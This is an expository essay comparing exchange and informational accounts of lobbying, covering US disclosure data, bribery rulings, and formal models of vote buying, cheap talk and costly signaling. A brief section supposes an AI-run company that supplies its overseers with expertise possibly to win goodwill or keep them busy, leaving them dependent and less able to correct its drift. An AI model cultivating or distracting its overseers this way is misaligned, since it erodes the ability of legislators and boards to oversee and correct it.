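# Does lobbying inform or buy? Two accounts of lobbying spending and what each implies for AI-run organizations

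## What lobbying spending is, and the two accounts of what it does

Organizations lobby when they try to influence public officials by dealing directly with them and their staffs. Companies, trade associations, unions and campaign groups do it, and in the United States they spend billions of dollars a year on it. Scholars have disagreed since the 1960s about what they get for the money.

An invented example illustrates most of the disagreement. A company that makes water-treatment equipment learns that a congressional committee is preparing a bill on drinking-water standards. Its lobbyist gives the committee a technical analysis of the contaminants, with cost estimates for towns of different sizes, and draft text for two sections of the bill. The staff find the analysis sound and use much of the text.

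One can read this as a payment, since the company gave the chair a free analysis that would have taken committee staff several weeks, and the company's wording ended up in the bill. One can also read it as evidence, since the company knew what treatment costs and the chair did not, and she changed her mind about the standard when she saw the numbers. Or she may not have changed her mind at all. She had wanted such a bill for years and had nobody to write it, so the company in effect lent her some staff. The same documents change hands in all three versions. To tell which is right, an outsider would have to know what the chair believed beforehand and what she would have done without the help, and outsiders seldom know either.

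### What counts as lobbying spending, and how much there is

Lobbying spending is the money an organization pays its own staff or hired firms to influence public officials. It covers salaries, fees and research. None of it goes to the officials, and *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Richter, 2013) includes this condition in its definition of lobbying. Campaign contributions are a separate category, made up of money that donors give to candidates and parties, often through a political action committee (PAC), a fund that pools donations from an organization's members or employees. A third category, independent political spending, pays for advertising and other election work by groups that do not coordinate with any candidate's campaign.

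Most of what researchers know about American lobbying comes from reports required by the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which Congress tightened in 2007. Lobbyists and lobbying firms must register each client and report every quarter what the client paid, who did the work, and which issues and bills they worked on. These reports are incomplete. A person counts as a client's lobbyist only if the work takes more than a fifth of her time and involves more than one contact with officials, so the engineer who wrote the water company's analysis and never met a staffer need not be named. Small companies that lobby through a trade association generally do not report their dues. Lobbyists also do not have to name the legislators they approached, so research on who gets lobbied relies on surveys or on inference from spending, as de Figueiredo and Richter point out.

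The *Lobbying Database* of the Center for Responsive Politics, now called OpenSecrets, put federal lobbying spending at $1.45 billion in 1998 and $3.55 billion in 2010. *Empirical Models of Lobbying* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2019) gives a range of $3 billion to $3.5 billion a year for the preceding decade, compared with $200 million to $250 million a year in PAC donations to candidates. For 2025, Bloomberg Government (2026) counted about $5.3 billion. These figures are approximate because a client and the firm it hires may both report the same fee. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* mentions this problem and adds that, after inflation, the earlier record was set in 2009 and 2025 probably equaled or passed it. Real growth since 2009 is therefore much smaller than the raw dollars suggest.

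Corporations and trade associations account for over 84 percent of federal lobbying spending, according to estimates that de Figueiredo and Richter collect, and groups that organize around an issue or ideology account for about 2 percent. Only about one listed company in ten lobbies on its own behalf, but a company that lobbied last year has a 92 percent chance of lobbying this year.

How far lobbying spending exceeds election money depends on what one counts as election money. In the 2010s, lobbying spending was at least twelve times PAC donations to candidates. De Figueiredo and Richter put the ratio at roughly five for 2012 because they also count super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they stay independent of the candidates. Super PACs arose after the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010. That year, 83 of them spent $60 million; in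 the 2018 election cycle, close to 2,400 raised $1.5 billion and spent a little over $800 million. Some nonprofit groups also spend on elections without disclosing their donors, and this "dark money" peaked at almost $320 million in 2012. *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections*, from the advocacy group Public Citizen, put federal corporate spending on those elections at $646 million.

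Organizations spend most of this money on lobbyists rather than campaign contributions, which is weak evidence for the information account. If they were buying policy, one might expect more of the money to go where officials can receive it. But a small payment may be enough to secure a valuable favor, and officials can want things other than campaign money.

### Exchange, persuasion and subsidy

On the exchange account, lobbyists trade something of value for votes or policy. Scholars also call this influence-buying or vote-buying, though Foster (2021), in *Testing theories of lobbying*, finds "vote-buying" too narrow. A committee chair might schedule certain bills in return for a lucrative job after retirement. A member might spend more time on a lobbyist's priorities in return for a contribution to a friendly PAC. The bookkeeping above is of limited help because a single deal like this can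 involve both the lobbyist's fee, which counts as lobbying spending, and the contribution, which does not.

If lobbying buys votes, Foster argues, lobbyists get the most for their money from officials who disagree with them only weakly. Committed supporters would have voted the lobbyist's way for free, and committed opponents cost too much to sway. The harm is that policy shifts toward whoever can pay, and officials shift it for reasons unrelated to its merits.

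Informational lobbying is the rival view that lobbyists supply knowledge. De Figueiredo and Richter define lobbying itself this way, as the transfer of information in private meetings between interest groups and politicians or their staffs. They classify illegal transfers of money as bribes, which they leave to the study of corruption. But they count threats and commitments as information, along with statistics and forecasts, and they include whether business leaders will support a politician at the next election among the things she wants to know. A lobbyist who answers that question has told her something true and useful, but he may also have told her what she must do to get that support. Their definition is therefore broad enough to cover some of what the exchange account describes.

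Informational lobbying comes in two versions, and much of the later argument depends on the difference between them. In the first, persuasion, lobbyists supply evidence to change what officials believe. The chair in the water example receives facts she lacked from a source with an interest in her conclusion, and has to decide how far to trust them. The natural targets are undecided officials. But a group may also brief its allies so that lobbying from the other side doesn't sway them, and Foster presumes that a message is easier to believe when speaker and listener want similar things. Persuasion does harm when the evidence is false or selective and nobody with the opposite interest has the means to answer it. Foster notes that even accurate evidence can tilt policy, because wealthy interests choose which questions to investigate.

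On the subsidy account, lobbyists give research, drafting and political intelligence to officials who already agree with them, so that those officials can do more. The help does not change anyone's mind. An ally is an official who already wants what the lobbying group wants on the issue in question, even if she opposes the group on every other issue. The help often works as a matching grant, growing with the effort she puts into the lobbyist's issue. Lobbyists should therefore help allies, above all those on the right committee, and avoid helping opponents, because free staff work would only make an opponent more effective. The danger is that officials neglect other issues they care about. If a legislator sincerely favors both clean water and better schools, but only the water company sends her drafts, she will get more done on water while her work on schools waits, even though nobody has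 deceived or bribed her.

In all these accounts, a lobbyist needs access, meaning an official's time and attention, before making a case. The accounts differ on how lobbyists get it. An official might grant access because she finds the lobbyist's information useful, because the lobbyist offers to do her work, or in exchange for something.

The two accounts predict different targets, which looks like an obvious way to test them, and the evidence on whom groups lobby is fairly consistent. De Figueiredo and Richter report growing agreement that groups lobby their allies, as well as marginal legislators on both sides of an issue, but not staunch enemies. Groups focus particularly on committee chairs and party leaders. Most writers have taken the lobbying of allies as support for an informational view.

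Foster gives two reasons for doubt. First, a politician who agrees with a group about a policy may still disagree about its priority, so the group may have to buy her time. Lobbying that looks like help for an ally would then be a purchase. Second, the alliance may itself be the product of earlier lobbying, which can go on for decades. Given these objections, even a complete list of who met whom would not settle the question, though the objections do not show that the exchange account is right.

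The results of lobbying are also hard to measure. A firm often lobbies to keep a rule as it is, and when it succeeds, there is no change in the law to observe. Bombardini and Trebbi give this as one reason economists find it so hard to establish what firms obtain. They also note that economists have mostly built and tested models of exchange, while political scientists and sociologists have usually started from information. There is far more empirical work on exchange, but Bombardini and Trebbi warn against treating this as evidence that exchange is the better account, because data on what officials needed to know and what lobbyists told them are extremely hard to get. They decline to say whether lobbying is good or bad, but they cite Pew surveys from 2018 and 2019 in which 53 percent of Americans called the role of lobbyists and interest groups in Washington a "very big problem".

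### Where the law draws the line

Bribery in American law requires a quid pro quo, a benefit given to an official in return for an official act. The leading modern ruling on what counts as an official act is the Supreme Court's *McDonnell v. United States* (2016). Jonnie Williams, who headed a company that sold a dietary supplement, had given Governor Robert McDonnell of Virginia and his wife $175,000 in loans, gifts and other benefits. Williams wanted the state's public universities to run studies of the supplement. The governor arranged meetings for him, contacted other officials and hosted events. A jury convicted both McDonnells of corruption.

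The Court unanimously threw out the governor's convictions, the only ones before it. It held that an official act is a decision or action on a specific matter that involves a formal exercise of governmental power. Setting up a meeting or calling another official does not qualify by itself. Pressing another official to perform an official act does, and so does agreeing to perform one, even if the act never happens. Conscientious officials arrange meetings for constituents all the time, and the justices worried that a broader rule would put them at risk of prosecution for it.

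Williams also sent the governor a ready-made research protocol, similar to the water company's draft, and suggested using it to start a study at two Virginia medical schools. Prosecutors based the bribery case on the loans and gifts. The protocol was part of what Williams was asking for, and he did not recall any response to it.

*Snyder v. United States* (2024) concerned a truck company that paid the mayor of Portage, Indiana, $13,000 the year after the city awarded it contracts for about $1.1 million worth of trash trucks. The mayor said the money was for consulting. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the federal statute covering state and local officials forbids bribes but not gratuities, which are rewards for acts already done. A payment made after the act is still a bribe if the parties agreed to it beforehand. Separate provisions forbid federal officials to take either,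 with prison terms of up to 15 years for a bribe and two for a gratuity.

Legality is a poor guide to which account is correct, because the law permits conduct that fits either one. A company that gives a committee a good analysis and asks for nothing specific in return is well within the law. A fair amount of what the exchange account describes is also lawful. A businessman whose generosity gets him a meeting has obtained something valuable, but under *McDonnell* the meeting alone does not make it bribery, even though he and the official may have broken ethics rules.

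### The case of an AI-run organization

Suppose AI systems run the water company. In an AI-run organization, AI systems make most of the operating decisions, including political ones, while humans own or supervise it. The systems decide which bills to follow, write the analyses and choose which committee members receive them. An overseer is a legislator, regulator, auditor or board member with authority over the organization, so the committee chair and the company's own board members are overseers here.

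The worry specific to an AI-run organization is drift, its movement away from the goals that its human owners or supervisors would endorse. Drift may be gradual and need not break any law. An older worry is capture, in which an official body regularly serves the interests of those it is supposed to regulate. Each can make the other worse. Overseers should notice drift and correct it, but they are badly placed to do either if they have come to depend on the organization for their understanding of it.

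An AI-run organization might give its overseers a lot of good expertise because it has nothing to hide and wants them well informed. It might also do so to win their goodwill or keep them busy with other matters, and the work might be just as good. Should the overseers take such help as reassurance or as a warning?

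## Lobbying as a purchase of policy, 1963 to 2003

In 1963 Raymond Bauer, Ithiel de Sola Pool and Lewis Dexter published a study of how American business tried to influence trade policy. They found that lobbyists spent most of their effort on legislators who already supported them strongly. As Hall and Deardorff (2006) recount in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, the three researchers saw lobbyists mainly as "service bureaus" for legislators, or "adjuncts" to their staffs, and thought their supposed power to persuade Congress was more "propaganda" than fact.

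Other scholars of the 1960s agreed. Lester Milbrath observed that "most members of Congress hear what they want to hear", so legislators filtered any information from lobbyists through opinions they already held. On this evidence, interest groups had much less power than their critics feared.

The finding that lobbyists mostly ran errands for their friends in Congress fit pluralism, a school of thought that saw politics as a contest among many groups. According to a Cato Institute book review, pluralists tended to approve of interest groups as a way to represent citizens and control government.

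### The reaction

The political scientists Grant McConnell and Theodore Lowi and the economist George Stigler criticized the pluralists. McConnell accepted in 1966 that almost any determined group could get some share of power, but he argued that some groups had used the opportunity far better than others and some had been unable to use it at all. Hall and Deardorff trace to these critics the view that interest groups are rational opportunists seeking rents, and that some capture public authority altogether. A rent is income beyond what a competitive market would allow. A tariff can provide one by keeping out foreign goods, and a licensing rule can do so by keeping out new firms, so an industry may want regulation badly enough to pay for it.

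Economists began to model what the price of policy would be if it were for sale. Most of these models assume that legislators implicitly trade votes for campaign contributions, so they are an awkward guide to lobbying spending, which excludes contributions. Hall and Deardorff complain that the lobbyist in such a model merely carries out the deal, and that her information and arguments have no effect on the legislator. The models are still useful here because they show what buying policy would look like, and because contributions are the easiest payment to observe.

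### Protection for sale

Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, wrote the best-known model of this kind. They treat tariffs and other trade policies as goods, with a policymaker as the seller and interest groups as the buyers. The policymaker wants contributions, but she also cares how well off the public is. She picks the policy that gives the highest value of

*C* + *aW*

where *C* is total contributions, *W* is public welfare in dollars, and *a* is the weight she puts on a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. A politician with *a* = 0.1 would give up ten dollars of public welfare for one dollar of contributions. The higher *a* is, the more public-spirited she is.

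Each interest group offers the policymaker a payment that depends on the policy she chooses. A steel lobby might promise $1 million for a 10 percent tariff and $1.5 million for a 15 percent tariff. Grossman and Helpman (2000), in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy*, call such an offer a contribution schedule. They let it take any form, as long as no payment is negative. Each group makes its offer knowing that the others are bidding too, and the policymaker then weighs all the offers against the effect on the public.

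Suppose a policy would give one firm $10 million and cost everyone else $30 million. Public welfare, which includes the firm's gain, falls by $20 million. The politician loses *a* × $20 million by adopting the policy, so she agrees only if the firm pays her at least that much. With *a* = 0.1, the price is $2 million and the firm keeps $8 million. With *a* = 0.4, it pays $8 million and keeps $2 million. At *a* = 0.5, the payment uses up the firm's whole gain, and above 0.5 no payment can satisfy both of them. Tyutin and Zaporozhets (2017), in *On Legislative Lobbying under Political Uncertainty*, also derive a single legislator's price as her weight on welfare times the welfare loss.

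A small payment can therefore accompany a large distortion. At *a* = 0.1, a politician receives a $2 million contribution for a policy that costs everyone else $30 million. For a politician with *a* = 0.01, the contribution would fall to $200,000 and the loss would stay the same. Anyone who judged the two by the contributions they received would think the second less corrupt, even though she cares a tenth as much about the public.

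The firm gets this bargain because nobody bids against it. If the people who stand to lose $30 million were organized, they could pay the politician to refuse. The firm would offer up to $10 million, and adopting the policy costs her the equivalent of $2 million at *a* = 0.1, so the losers would have to pay her $8 million to keep the better policy.

With many industries, the model gives a formula for how much protection each one gets. One part of the formula is the same for every industry and depends on *a* and on the share of the population that belongs to an organized group, while the other part varies by industry. An organized industry gets more protection if its output is large compared with imports, because its owners then gain a lot from a higher price. It also gets more if demand for imports responds little to price, because a tariff then has less effect on what people buy and the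 policymaker has less damage to charge for.

Grossman and Helpman later applied this reasoning to free trade agreements and concluded that harmful agreements can be easier to pass than beneficial ones. An agreement harms the public if it leads members to buy from each other what they could get more cheaply from outside. Exporters gain from such an agreement and industries that compete with imports lose little, so some groups will pay for it and few will pay to stop it. An agreement that created new trade would do more good, but it would also threaten firms and workers who would pay to stop it.

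They also used elections to explain why a politician would put any weight on public welfare. Parties can spend contributions on advertising, which sways voters who know little about the issues, while better-informed voters judge the parties by their policies. A party gives welfare more weight when more voters are informed or when advertising is less effective.

### How much weight politicians put on public welfare

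Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in a paper also titled *Protection for Sale*, tested the model on American trade protection in 1983. The pattern across industries fitted the model's basic predictions, but they estimated *a* at between 50 and 88, which they called "surprisingly high". According to Grossman and Helpman, the same estimates suggest that most voters have an interest group representing them, in which case much of the bidding would cancel out.

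Tyutin and Zaporozhets list two lower estimates. They report that Bradford (2001) found that politicians value a dollar of contributions about 15 percent more than a dollar of national income, which puts *a* close to 1. They give a range of 3 to 8 for Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000), but elsewhere they cite that study as evidence of a very high weight on welfare, so the range deserves some caution.

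The deal in the example fails under any of these estimates. Taken literally, they mean that contributions can buy only policies that do little net harm. A politician with *a* = 50 would want $1 billion to accept a net loss of $20 million, so a firm with $10 million to gain could buy only policies whose net cost to the country was $200,000 or less.

But they are hard to take literally. Economists also report large losses from distorted policy alongside small contributions, and a politician with a high *a* would have demanded far larger contributions in return for losses of that size. Tyutin and Zaporozhets call this the "paradox of high *α*", where *α* is their symbol for *a*. Part of the problem may be that the model gives lobbies too much power. Song (2008), in a paper also titled *Protection for Sale*, objects that the model essentially lets lobbies set the agenda, has them offer a payment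 for every possible policy, and leaves out the legislative process. If real lobbies are weaker than that, low tariffs may partly reflect their weakness, and estimates from the model would overstate how much politicians care about public welfare.

### Buying a majority

In Grossman and Helpman's model, a single policymaker decides. But a lobby that wants a legislature to pass a bill has to choose which members to pay, and if it faces no rival, it will look for the cheapest majority. If a bill has 45 sure votes and needs 51, the lobby should seek the other six from the members closest to indifference.

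A lobby facing a rival can sometimes spend less by buying more votes than it needs. Suppose nine legislators have no opinion on a bill that needs five votes. One lobby pays for support, and a second lobby, which would spend up to $1.2 million to stop the bill, can then bid some of the votes away. If the first lobby pays only five members, its rival needs to win over one, so each of the five must get $1.2 million to stay loyal, for a total of $6 million. If it pays seven, the rival needs to win over three, so $400,000 each is enough, for a total of $2.8 million. Paying all nine costs $2.16 million. Groseclose and Snyder (1996) and Banks (2000) worked out when a lobby should buy these extra votes.

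When legislators have opinions of their own, as real ones do, the money goes mainly to members near the middle, because a payment from either side can change their votes and those votes can decide the outcome. A lobby may also pay some weak supporters to keep the other side from buying their votes. It has little reason to pay committed supporters, whose votes its rival could not afford, or committed opponents, whose votes it could not afford itself.

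A lobby might win a vote for almost nothing by using a scheme from Dal Bó (2007), which Tyutin and Zaporozhets describe. It might promise each member a large sum if her yes vote is decisive and a token payment if it is not. Each member is then better off voting yes, whatever she expects her colleagues to do. When they all vote yes, no single vote is decisive, so the lobby owes only the token payments. Tyutin and Zaporozhets point out that the scheme is harder to carry out if the lobby does not know how much each member would demand.

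### Deals that no court will enforce

All of these bargains depend on both sides keeping their word, because neither can go to court to enforce them. A legislator who has taken the money can still vote as she likes, and a lobby can refuse to pay once it has the vote.

Snyder (1992) answered that interest groups invest in politicians over many years, so each side behaves well to keep the relationship going. McCarty and Rothenberg (1996) doubted this, because the short-run temptation to cheat makes it hard for either side to commit to a long alliance. If a legislator votes a donor's way in the hope of future contributions, she should return to her own preferences once she has decided not to run again. According to Magee's *Why Do Political Action Committees Give Money to Candidates?*, Bronars and Lott (1997) tested this and found that contributions to retiring members fell a great deal, but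 their voting did not change significantly. Bronars and Lott concluded that PACs help elect people who already agree with them. The result is evidence against the view that contributions buy votes, though a retiring member may still vote the donor's way in the hope of a job in the same industry.

Stratmann (1998), in *The Market for Congressional Votes*, proposed a quicker deal that needs less trust. In Hall and Deardorff's summary, the group makes a down payment before the vote and gives more after seeing how the legislator voted. Stratmann found that farm PACs increased their contributions in the weeks around votes on farm subsidies. According to Magee, the increase was larger than the one around primary elections but smaller than the one around the general election. This pattern is hard to explain if PACs only want to elect their allies, since they would then have no reason to time contributions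 to farm votes.

The amounts are much less convincing as evidence of vote buying. According to Hall and Deardorff, farm PACs increased their contributions by $180 during debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 during debate on the 1990 bill. They suggest that these are implausibly low prices for a vote.

These sums include only the extra money that came in around the vote, so they understate the PACs' total giving. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) cites an earlier estimate by Stratmann that a $3,000 contribution from sugar PACs made a yes vote almost certain. The sugar program survived a vote on the 1985 farm bill by 267 to 146, and he calculated that it would have lost 203 to 210 without the contributions. At $3,000 each, those 64 additional yes votes come to $192,000. Even the higher price for a vote is tiny compared with the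 $1.1 billion a year that a government study later estimated was transferred from consumers to sugar producers and processors.

### Money for friends

Vote-buying models predict that money will go to undecided legislators, but PACs give most to legislators who already agree with them. One reply, close to Foster's point about priorities, is that PACs are buying effort, such as amendments and committee work. Hall proposed this himself, with Frank Wayman, in 1990. But in 2006 he and Deardorff pointed out that half of all PAC contributions were well under $1,000, which is not much for the time of a legislator who receives thousands of them. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate of about $10,000 for an hour of a legislator's time. None of this is puzzling on the subsidy account, because lobbyists are giving their allies free help and have nothing to buy from them.

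Groups with nothing to trade also gain access to legislators. Few public interest groups and think tanks have a PAC, and many lack a large membership to mobilize at an election. Yet congressional offices regularly invite them to testify and sometimes seek them out. The exchange account could still explain how companies lobby, but it cannot easily explain why legislators make time for these groups.

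Giving to friends also makes it hard to tell whether contributions change votes. If a union PAC gives to pro-union members, contributions and votes will be correlated even if the money has no effect. Ansolabehere and colleagues surveyed nearly 40 studies of roll-call voting in Congress. In about three cases out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support.

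They then ran their own analysis of House members' votes from 1978 to 1994, using the scores from 0 to 100 that the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gives members for voting its way. In a typical model, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a change of at most 2 points, while a change in the party holding the seat was associated with more than 30. When they compared each member's scores across years in which the member received more or less money, the effect of contributions disappeared. This is good evidence that corporate money does not change a member's general voting record. It is weaker evidence about a single clause in a farm bill, and it does not cover what members do before a bill comes to a vote.

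A later study, *Vote Buying in the US Congress* (2019), found more support for vote buying by looking only at close votes across two decades in the House. If lobbies buy just enough support to pass a bill, more bills should barely pass than barely fail, and contributions should follow the same pattern. The study links narrowly passed bills to well-timed contributions. Party leaders could also produce narrow victories by holding a vote only once they have the numbers, so the argument depends heavily on the timing of the money. If the result holds, contributions could matter on contested bills and still hardly show in an average over hundreds of votes.

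### Tullock's puzzle

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaign spending that year was about $200 million. At a normal rate of return, donors could have got back $250 million to $300 million, yet government spending and regulation involved hundreds of billions. For the 2000 election, candidates, parties and organizations raised about $3 billion, while the federal government spent $2 trillion.

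Farm subsidies are the usual example. Ansolabehere and colleagues report that crop producers and processors contributed $3.3 million in 2000 and that federal crop loans and price supports came to $22.1 billion. Using slightly different figures, Bombardini and Trebbi calculate a return of about $6,000 for every dollar contributed. This assumes that Congress would have paid farmers nothing without the contributions, which is surely wrong. But even if contributions accounted for only one percent of the subsidies, the return would still be about $60 per dollar.

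The "Protection for Sale" model can explain a low price for policy, since a politician who cares little about the public sells cheaply, but it doesn't explain why firms don't buy more. A firm that could earn $6,000 on a dollar would give more, and firms that had never contributed would start. Yet 40 percent of Fortune 500 companies had no PAC in 2000, and only 4 percent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were near the legal limit of $10,000.

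Some models allow a buyer to get large policy favors for very little money. Ansolabehere (2013), in *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?*, describes an extreme case in which many politicians compete for the support of one firm. Ansolabehere and colleagues find it unrealistic for these models to assume that no other donors will enter the market. Politicians can also have the advantage, since a committee chair who controls what reaches the floor may collect large sums by threatening an industry with regulation and then leaving it alone.

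Their own explanation is that most people give to campaigns much as they give to charity, because they care about politics or because a friend asked them, and not as an investment. About 21 million people gave an average of roughly $115 each in the 2000 election cycle, too little to expect a policy in return. If this explanation is right, total giving should follow income. In elections for governor from 1976 to 2000, campaign spending rose about in step with personal income, and once they took income into account, state government spending made no difference to campaign spending.

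These small donors also weaken the groups that do want favors, because a candidate who can get money elsewhere has less reason to sell a vote. When a House race gets close, candidates raise most of the extra money from individuals, whose share of the funds rises from 48 percent in safe seats to 60 percent in close ones. Business PACs still tend to behave like investors, giving more to party leaders and committee chairs, and Ansolabehere and colleagues allow that such PACs may earn a normal return on small sums. Their argument explains total contributions better than it explains the farm lobby.

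Bombardini and Trebbi (2007), in *Votes or Money?*, look instead for a payment that earlier calculations missed. Politicians want contributions because they want votes, and some groups can offer votes directly. In congressional districts, an industry's contributions rise with the number of people it employs and then fall, and the largest employers are almost never the largest donors. AARP, which represents older Americans, contributes nothing, although legislators in several surveys called it the most influential group in Washington. Senator Dennis DeConcini of Arizona gave the example of a defense contractor that had given him $5,000 and employed 15,000 people in his state. He said the jobs mattered far more to him, because those workers would vote, but that he could not ignore the money.

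Bombardini and Trebbi later estimated that winning one more vote through campaigning costs $200 to $400. About 4 million voters had ties to farming or agribusiness in 2000. At $400 each, their votes were worth $1.6 billion to politicians, and counting that sum as part of the payment cuts the return from about $6,000 per dollar to $13.70. At $200 each, the return would be about $27.

The correction removes most of the puzzle, but it changes what "buying" means. A senator who protects farm subsidies because her constituents are farmers is doing roughly what they elected her to do, whereas the exchange account was supposed to describe something less innocent. The number of votes is also uncertain. *Do Campaign Contributions from Farmers Influence Agricultural Policy?* puts farmers at only about 1 percent of the population and infers that they have to rely on money. Bombardini and Trebbi's 4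 million also includes people connected with agribusiness, an unknown number of whom base their votes on farm policy.

The calculation may also leave out other money. The Intercept's *How Much Does a Politician Cost?* (2017) reports a Roosevelt Institute study which found that academic work overlooks as much as half of the money that goes into elections. Doubling the farm lobby's contributions would still leave a return of about $3,000 per dollar. The largest omission is lobbying spending. Ansolabehere and colleagues take its size as a sign that many groups consider lobbying more important than contributions. They suggest that contributions may help a group get access, and with it a chance to provide information. But at the time they found surprisingly little evidence that lobbying influenced policy.

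Kang (2016), whose work Bombardini and Trebbi review, later applied an exchange model directly to lobbying spending, using 538 energy policies that came before a single Congress. About 8 percent of them became law, and lobbying changed a policy's chances by less than half a percentage point. The groups still earned returns of 137 to 152 percent because, by Kang's estimates, the average policy was worth more than $500 million, so even a small change in its chances was valuable. Bombardini and Trebbi suspect that the model may be misspecified, since the effect seems too small and the policy values too large. The model also has no role for information. It relates what groups spent to what became law, and the money could have gone to favors or to evidence.

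## Lobbying as evidence from an interested party, 1982 to 2001

Bombardini and Trebbi distinguish exchange models, in which the firm and the politician know the same things, from informational models, in which the firm knows more than the politician and is also biased. In informational models, the politician would like to use what the firm knows, but the firm has a reason to mislead her.

The water company's engineers know how dangerous the contaminants are, but the committee chair does not. She wants a strict standard if the danger is serious and a loose one if it is slight. The company sells treatment equipment, so in either case it wants a stricter standard than she does. When its lobbyist reports a serious danger, he may be telling her what the engineers found or exaggerating to sell equipment.

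A lobbyist may also have information about voters. Hall and Deardorff describe a 1991 argument by John Mark Hansen that legislators who want to be re-elected are often unsure which positions will help them. A group that knows a district well can tell a legislator that its position is popular there. She again has to judge whether to trust the group, because it wants her to believe this whether or not it is true.

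### When talk is free

Crawford and Sobel built the standard model of this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A well-informed sender reports to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk because reports are free and the sender can say anything. Grossman and Helpman applied the model to lobbying in *Special Interest Politics* (2001). A version with two possible situations is simple enough to work by hand.

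Suppose the right strictness for the water standard is either 0 or 10, and the chair thinks the two are equally likely. She wants the policy to match the right level. The company wants it higher than the right level by *b*, its bias, which she knows. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and what that side wants, so a miss of 6 is a loss of 36.

With *b* = 3, the company tells the truth. If the right level is 0, it wants a policy of 3. An honest report leads to a policy of 0 and a loss of 9, while a successful lie leads to a policy of 10 and a loss of 49. If the right level is 10, the company wants 13, so it has no reason to understate the danger. The chair can therefore believe the lobbyist even though she knows he is biased.

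With *b* = 6, the company would like a policy of 6 when the right level is 0. Its loss is now 36 if it reports honestly and 16 if it lies and is believed, so it gains 20 by lying. Since it would report a serious danger in either case, the chair learns nothing from its report. She ignores it and sets the policy at 5.

| Bias | Right level | Company's loss at policy 0 | Company's loss at policy 10 | Gain from a policy of 10 |
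|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 49 | −40 |
| 3 | 10 | 169 | 9 | 160 |
| 6 | 0 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 6 | 10 | 256 | 36 | 220 |

The company gains from lying once *b* exceeds 5, half the distance between the two levels. The chair then can't trust it and has to guess, so she sets the policy at 5. A company with a bias of 6 loses 1 if the right level is 0 and 121 if it is 10, an average of 61. It would lose 36 either way if the chair could trust it. The chair loses 25 when she guesses and would lose nothing if she could trust the company. Both would be better off if the company could commit to telling the truth, but it has no way to do so.

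The company's honesty at *b* = 3 depends on there being only two levels, because the only possible lie is a very large one. If the right level can fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the company can exaggerate a little, and the chair will expect it to. Crawford and Sobel showed that the sender then divides the range into intervals and reveals only which one contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the proof that such reports can work and gives a correct proof.

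With a bias of 1 and all levels equally likely, the company can credibly report no more than whether the right level is above or below 3. The chair sets the policy at 6.5 if the report is "above" and 1.5 if it is "below". When the right level is exactly 3, the company wants 4, which is midway between the two policies, so it is indifferent between the reports. It prefers the lower policy when the right level is below 3 and the higher policy when it is above 3, so it has no reason to lie. With a bias of 2.5 or more, it cannot credibly report anything.

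Crawford and Sobel also showed, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. This result formally supports Foster's presumption that messages are easier to believe between people who want similar things. It also gives a lobbyist one reason to talk to friendly legislators, although the message is of little use to those who would vote his way regardless.

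### Paying to be believed

In *Lobbying and asymmetric information* (1992), Potters and van Winden quote a 1973 remark that much of the pressure on government comes as "freely provided 'objective' studies". They ask why a policymaker would give such studies any attention if she understands the motives of the interest group providing them. They conclude that when the group's interests partly conflict with hers, lobbying can inform her only if it costs the group something.

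Suppose the company with a bias of 6 must spend 30, in the same units as its losses, to lobby. If the right level is 0, a successful lie would gain it only 20, so it doesn't lobby. If the right level is 10, it gains 220 when the chair believes it, so it lobbies. The chair can therefore infer from the lobbying that the danger is serious. Any cost between 20 and 220 has this effect. Below 20, a company would also pay to lie, and above 220, even an honest company wouldn't lobby.

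Economists call this costly signaling. In the best-known example, Michael Spence's job market model, a degree can impress employers even if the student learned nothing useful, because a less able student would have found it too hard to get. Similarly, the chair need not read the company's report. Potters and van Winden found that a policymaker responds to the characteristics of the group that sends a message, not to the message's content.

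They added that the group's preferences must carry information in the "right direction". The water company meets this condition because a strict standard is worth more to it when the danger is serious. If a group gained most from a strict standard when the water was clean, its spending would be evidence against the standard, so it would have no reason to spend.

Even when lobbying has a suitable cost, it may be an imperfect signal. Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, found a semi-separating outcome that the original paper had missed, in which the group's behavior only partly reveals what it knows. This outcome can arise when the cost of lobbying is intermediate and the policymaker already leans toward the group's side. A group with nothing to report still doesn't lobby, but a group with a true case sometimes doesn't either, because it hopes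 the policymaker will side with it anyway. Lobbying therefore still proves the group's case, but the policymaker can't be sure whether a group that doesn't lobby has one.

Grossman and Helpman extended the model to a continuous range of situations and let the group choose how much to spend. *Endogenous Cost Lobbying* (de Figueiredo and Cameron, 2019) explains that the group "publicly burns money", though in practice the money can go to staff, surveys, expert consultants or elaborate reports. The official must be able to see how much the group spent. An elaborate report therefore works as a signal only while it is expensive to produce, and it may not be if AI writes it.

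In this version, a group that wants a higher policy spends more when the right level is higher, and the official can work out the exact level from the amount spent. Suppose the right level lies between 0 and 10. A company with a bias of 6 spends nothing when the right level is 0, 60 when it is 5 and 120 when it is 10. A company with a bias of 3 spends half as much at each level, because it is less tempted to exaggerate and the official needs less proof.

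### When the spending is worth it

Spending that produces nothing can still leave both sides better off. In the case with two levels and a lobbying cost of 30, the chair always learns the right policy, so her loss falls from 25 to zero. The company pays half the time, or 15 on average, but even including that cost, its average loss falls from 61 to 51. The spending lets the chair choose the right policy instead of guessing, even if nobody reads the report, whereas in "Protection for Sale" money moves policy away from what is best for the public.

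The company gains from lobbying only if the signal costs less than 50, because above that it spends more on average than it saves by informing the chair. With a bias of 8, a lie would gain the company 60, so the signal has to cost at least that much. The company then pays at least 30 on average to save 25, and would be better off if nobody could lobby. But it can't stop, because the chair would take its silence to mean that the water is safe.

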